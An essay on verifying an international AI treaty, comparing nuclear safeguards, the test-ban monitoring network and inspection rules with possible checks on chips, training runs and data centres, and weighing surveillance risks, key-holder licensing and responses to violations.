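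Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. States can send the agency more than their agreements require, such as details of uranium ore exports. AI developers could similarly publish more about incidents, audits and red-teaming results. They already publish "system cards" describing their models' abilities and risks, but each developer decides what to leave out.

Krawec rates hardware inventories low for now, because they need a central body with the power to demand them. Nuclear operators submit itemised lists of their material, and the agency checks whether

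unexplained loss = opening stock + arrivals − removals − closing stock

is close enough to zero. The same sum works for chips. If a data centre starts the year with 100,000, receives 20,000, scraps 5,000 and can show inspectors only 113,500, then 1,500 are missing. It doesn't work for computations or models. An hour of chip time leaves no stock to count, and someone who copies a model's weights takes nothing out of the inventory.

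Many other nuclear tools depend on measuring the material itself. For example, inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths because tiny particles can show years later that a plant has enriched uranium. A training run leaves no comparable physical trace, so AI verifiers have to collect evidence while the computation is running or arrange for commitments that they can check afterwards.

### A monitoring network that shares its data

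The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 offers a different model, in which every member can examine the evidence. Its network monitors for explosions underground, underwater and in the air, and samples the atmosphere for radioactive particles and gases. The CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the treaty's entry into force, says in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that 293 of the planned 321 stations had been certified by the end of 2025. The sites are in 89 countries.

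The host countries own and operate the monitoring stations, under the authority of an international secretariat. The treaty text, printed in the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998), requires the secretariat to give all parties equal access to all data, raw and processed. Experts in Vienna publish lists of suspicious events, but the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* leaves the final judgement about any event to the member states. No government can therefore hide the data from the others, and the secretariat doesn't have to accuse anyone.

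A country with no seismologists gains little from equal access to the data. The secretariat must therefore help any member analyse an event on request, free of charge if the effort required is reasonable, and the CTBTO distributes a software package called "NDC in a box" for national data centres. Since 2022, 17 countries have set up or revived such centres with its help. Outside researchers can get some data through free contracts, and 60 of them in 13 countries had access at the end of 2025. However, host countries must pay for the upkeep of the auxiliary seismic stations, which the CTBTO says is a significant challenge for many developing countries.

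An AI agreement could copy only part of the system for monitoring nuclear tests. A nuclear explosion sends waves through the earth to stations in many countries, so a state that falsifies its own station's readings still has to explain the readings from all the others. A data centre's traffic is recorded by taps in one building, so there are no outside readings to compare. The raw records also contain business secrets and private messages, whereas seismic readings contain little sensitive information.

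Members could still receive counts of registered chips, signed verdicts, reports of equipment failures and a daily root hash covering all of a site's commitments. If the parties picked samples with a public random number, any member could work out how many records the verifier should have opened and count the missing verdicts. That would expose a verifier who skipped checks or withheld an awkward result, but it wouldn't show that the verdicts were right.

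The treaty's inspection rules are also useful, although nobody can invoke them until the treaty enters into force. Any member may request an inspection, and the executive council then has 96 hours to decide. At least 30 of its 51 members must vote yes, so 22 can stop an inspection by abstaining. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it within 12 hours. But no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years, so an easy procedure doesn't guarantee that governments will use it.

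A test-ban inspection team can't include nationals of the accusing or accused country. For AI, that rule would often exclude both American and Chinese engineers, so the agency would have to train people from other countries. The inspected state may comment on the draft report and ask the secretariat not to circulate unrelated secrets, but it can't veto the findings. These rules put inspectors in a stronger position than METR had at Anthropic.

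The team has up to six days from the request to arrive. That is soon enough to look for radioactive gas seeping out of the ground, but an operator could wipe its disks in that time. An AI agreement would therefore need to count a missing record as a violation if the operator had committed to the record beforehand and the rules required keeping it.

### When inspection is itself a threat

A state may refuse inspectors even when it isn't cheating, because inspections that reveal enough to catch cheating may also show an enemy where to strike. If no level of access satisfies both sides, they can't make a deal. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem explains much of the world's arming.

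A simplified version of their model shows how the two requirements interact. One state monitors and the other is tempted to arm in secret. Let λ be the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, *G* the gain from success, *k* the cost of trying, and τ the chance that monitors catch an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The monitoring state offers a reward *R* for compliance, which the other loses if its cheating comes to light. Ignoring the small discount for waiting, the deal deters cheating when

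[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*R* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

Suppose two states are in dispute over matters worth 100 units. A conflict would give the monitoring state 60 and the other state 30, and destroy the remaining 10. Arming secretly would use up 0.5 units and have a 5% chance of gaining the other state 60, so its temptation to cheat is 0.05 × 60 − 0.5, or 2.5. If monitors catch only 10% of attempts, the reward for complying has to be at least 17 units on top of the 30 the other state would get from conflict, and no deal is possible because peace saves only 10. If monitors catch 60%, a reward of about 4 is enough, and the monitoring state can keep up to 66.

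But that state must also prefer the deal to a conflict. If its inspectors learn so much about the other state's defences that it now expects 70 from a conflict, it will do better by attacking than by keeping the 66 it gets from the deal. The other state can foresee this and refuse the inspections.

Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three cases. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, and the most successful agreement covered large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most superpower agreements were limited to arms that each side could monitor from outside. A government that wants to keep arming can also use the risk of spying as an excuse to refuse inspections,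 so official objections probably overstate the problem somewhat. Iraq's objection is harder to dismiss as an excuse, because Iraq turned out to have no stockpile to protect.

Confidential checking eases this trade-off by raising the chance of detection while revealing little else to the inspector. An article in Lawfare argues that such methods would let the United States and China verify an AI treaty without giving up their secrets. The methods work best on declared computations, and the most sensitive of these will need serious investment in data-centre security, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Harack and colleagues add that no civilian AI data centre is currently thought able to withstand a determined attack by a state with strong cyber forces.

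Cryptography can't hide a site's location or size from the inspectors who install a tap there, and they may also learn which power line it depends on. Armed forces that regard their chips as military assets won't want a rival to know this. Harack and colleagues suggest monitoring equipment that conceals its location, but they note that even a sensor reading with an exact time could reveal the site, because a loud sound reaches different places at different times.

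Confidentiality is even harder to protect in a search for undeclared data centres, because visits, interviews and spies all reveal things unrelated to AI. The trade-off between verification and confidentiality therefore remains severe for the check that most needs improving.

One option for a known site is a neutral data centre in a third country that the prover and verifier both guard and monitor. Nothing would enter or leave without both agreeing, and each could reserve the right to erase the data centre's memory in an emergency. The centre might hold only the computers that do the checking, or it might also run large AI workloads. If it ran those workloads, a country that abandoned the agreement would risk losing the chips it had placed there, which would make its promise more believable. Harack and colleagues think construction could start soon, but the security problems have no publicly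 known solution.

One proposal for serious disputes that software can't settle is to send in a human assessor, who would read the prover's secrets, report a yes or no, and then live apart from most of society for a time. The answer might even be signalled from the building with a flag that the other side could see from far away. This is an extreme measure, and neither government seems likely to use it often.

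### Would better checks change decisions?

Supporters of verification think distrust is blocking agreements that both powers would otherwise want. Amodo argues that the right tools would let both powers slow automated AI development without naively trusting each other. Scher and colleagues make verification central to their proposed halt to dangerous AI development for the same reason.

Dong, at Tsinghua University, agrees that technical work should come first. Dong writes that "the logic is sound, but the order is wrong" in the usual advice to rebuild trust and then cooperate, and recalls that Cold War rivals agreed to arms control without first establishing trust. But Dong also argues that good instruments may not be enough for Beijing, because American institutions write most of the standards for judging American companies' models, and terms such as "frontier threshold" can also be used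 to keep competitors out. Even a perfectly accurate check against such a standard would look to China like a check of compliance with another country's industrial policy.

Shih and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, argue more cautiously that verification could widen cooperation on risks that cross borders. They call for research that both the US and China trust, to prepare for more capable systems. The Institute for Progress similarly wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. Both arguments hold even if neither government wants a treaty now. The tools will take years to build, and a government that decides it wants a limit after an accident can't wait that long.

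States' willingness to accept checks can change quickly. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible between enemies. An article published by Tsinghua's CISS reports encouraging signs that China and the United States are starting to agree that AI safety is important. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* is less hopeful. It notes that Beijing announced the planned dialogue as a formal result of the May 2026 summit while Washington had issued no matching statement, and it predicts that concerns about access, verification and relative advantage will complicate the talks.

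Doubters think governments race mainly because they want to win. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, mocks the assumption that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals, though it is writing about arms control in general, not AI. Harack and colleagues, who favour verification, concede that on a pessimistic reading of history, states have never significantly restrained an important military technology that had no substitute. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, also point out that states that want to limit a technology's military uses don't want to lose its civilian ones. With AI, the same chips often serve both.

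The test-ban treaty provides some of the doubters' best evidence. When the US Senate rejected it in 1999, opponents argued, among other things, that nobody could verify it. The monitoring network was in its early stages then and is nearly complete now, but the Senate has not changed its decision. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 for reasons unrelated to the quality of the monitoring. Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* reports 178 ratifications, but the treaty still needs ratification by nine specific countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

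The network has still been useful. It gives members data they could not collect alone, and the CTBTO credits the treaty and its monitoring with strengthening the norm against tests. But better verification wasn't enough to bring the treaty into force. The Chemical Weapons Convention is evidence that better verification can help states reach agreement, because it had to wait until the verification problem was solved. However, chemical weapons also had substitutes, and governments may not see any for advanced AI.

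Distrust is therefore one obstacle among several, and there is little evidence that it is the main one. If either government would refuse every limit even when certain that the other was complying, funding verification would improve preparedness and give some protection against accidents, but it would not lead to a treaty. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would improve its own safety work and share selected information about threats and ways to test for them. This would be useful even without a treaty.

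Leaders can also ignore evidence they have. The National Institute for Public Policy accuses Washington of being reluctant to confront violations for fear of harming the arms control process. The AI Futures Project's scenarios for how its Plan A might fail include regulators who defer to companies and officials who approve a weak safety case because they want to succeed. In these scenarios, the instruments work but people explain away the results. Sharing evidence with more countries makes this harder, because other governments can raise a violation that one government ignores.

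### Surveillance and control

A system that can detect banned uses of AI can also detect political dissent. The operator's plain records would contain what millions of people had asked their chatbots, and a government could order a company to search those records. The rival power will object if a search program steals its state secrets, but its presence doesn't protect these people, because two governments that want to find dissidents could both approve a program to search for them.

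Sealed facilities that release only verdicts would limit the damage, as would deadlines for destroying old records. Harack and colleagues propose that both sides inspect the checking code before it runs. Some of the test content must stay secret, which makes abuse possible, so the parties should at least publish the categories of use that the program may look for. An independent party could operate the third computer in the sealed facility and refuse any category not on that list. Inspectors should also follow the test-ban treaty's rule of starting with the least intrusive method, which here would mean checking totals and hashes before opening anyone's messages.

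The agreement could also give too much power to the countries that run it. If the United States and China monitored nearly all the world's chips, they could set rules for everyone and agree to exempt themselves. The test-ban treaty divides its 51 council seats among six regions, with ten for Africa, and reserves at least a third of each region's seats for countries with relevant capabilities. The two AI powers would probably resist a council that could outvote them, but third countries have some leverage because they buy the services and could host the neutral data centres. Harack and colleagues suggest using several hosts so that none could extract concessions by threatening to close its site.

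Chips that need regular licences give the most direct control, since whoever issues the licences can switch the chips off. If the prover issues its own under observation, it can leave the agreement without losing its computers. If the verifier issues them, the prover can't leave without risking its computers, but a foreign government can then shut down part of the prover's economy. Harack and colleagues therefore consider dividing the power to issue licences among several key holders.

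The number of signatures required matters a great deal. Suppose there are five key holders, and each has an independent 5% chance of becoming unavailable during a year. If all five must sign, the chance that licensing fails at some point is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%,

even if the failures are permanent and nobody acts in bad faith. If any three signatures are enough, it falls to about 0.1%. But three holders could then jointly license forbidden work, or refuse a licence to an honest country. With two keys each for the American and Chinese sides and one for a neutral state, the neutral state would decide every dispute. Its officials would come under enormous pressure.

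For most purposes, it would be safer if the verifiers who detect violations could not also switch chips off. They could report a violation and let governments decide how to respond. The exception would be a danger that could cause harm before governments had time to meet. The parties would have to define this exception narrowly and make any shutdown end automatically unless they voted to extend it.

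### What happens after a violation?

Under the test-ban treaty, a member worried about another's compliance can ask it for an explanation, which is due within 48 hours. After an inspection, the council considers whether a violation has occurred and whether the country that requested the inspection abused its rights. A country that makes a frivolous request may have to pay for the preparations and can temporarily lose its right to request inspections. If a violator doesn't correct the problem in time, the members can suspend its privileges, recommend collective measures and take the matter to the United Nations.

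None of these steps forces a powerful state to stop. The United States and China each have a veto in the UN Security Council, so either can block sanctions against itself. The process can be slow even when the accused state has no veto. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations in September 2005, and the Security Council imposed its first sanctions 15 months later, in December 2006. In the same amount of time, 30,000 H100s could complete five training runs of 10²⁶ operations.

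The accuser may also hesitate to publish its evidence. Coe and Vaynman describe a "disclosure dilemma" in which revealing that one state has cheated can weaken other states' reasons to comply or make later cheating harder to detect. Evidence from jointly operated equipment is easier to publish than evidence from spies, because everyone already knows the equipment exists.

Responses to violations will be more believable if the parties agree on them in advance and match them to the breach. For a late declaration, the verifier could increase the number of spot checks at the operator's expense. After an undeclared training run, the prover might have to surrender the weights to the sealed facility and stop work on them, though inspectors could never be certain that no copy remained. If the prover refused, the other parties could withhold chips and resume the work they had suspended. This threat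 is easy to believe, but carrying it out would restart the race the agreement was meant to prevent.

Some breaches will be accidents, or the work of a company that deceived its own government. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a channel with technical, industry and military specialists that would include consultation and review after an incident. Such a channel could give a government a few days to investigate and stop a violation by one of its companies before the other side treated it as state policy. The deadline would have to be short, because a government that was itself cheating would also ask for time to investigate.
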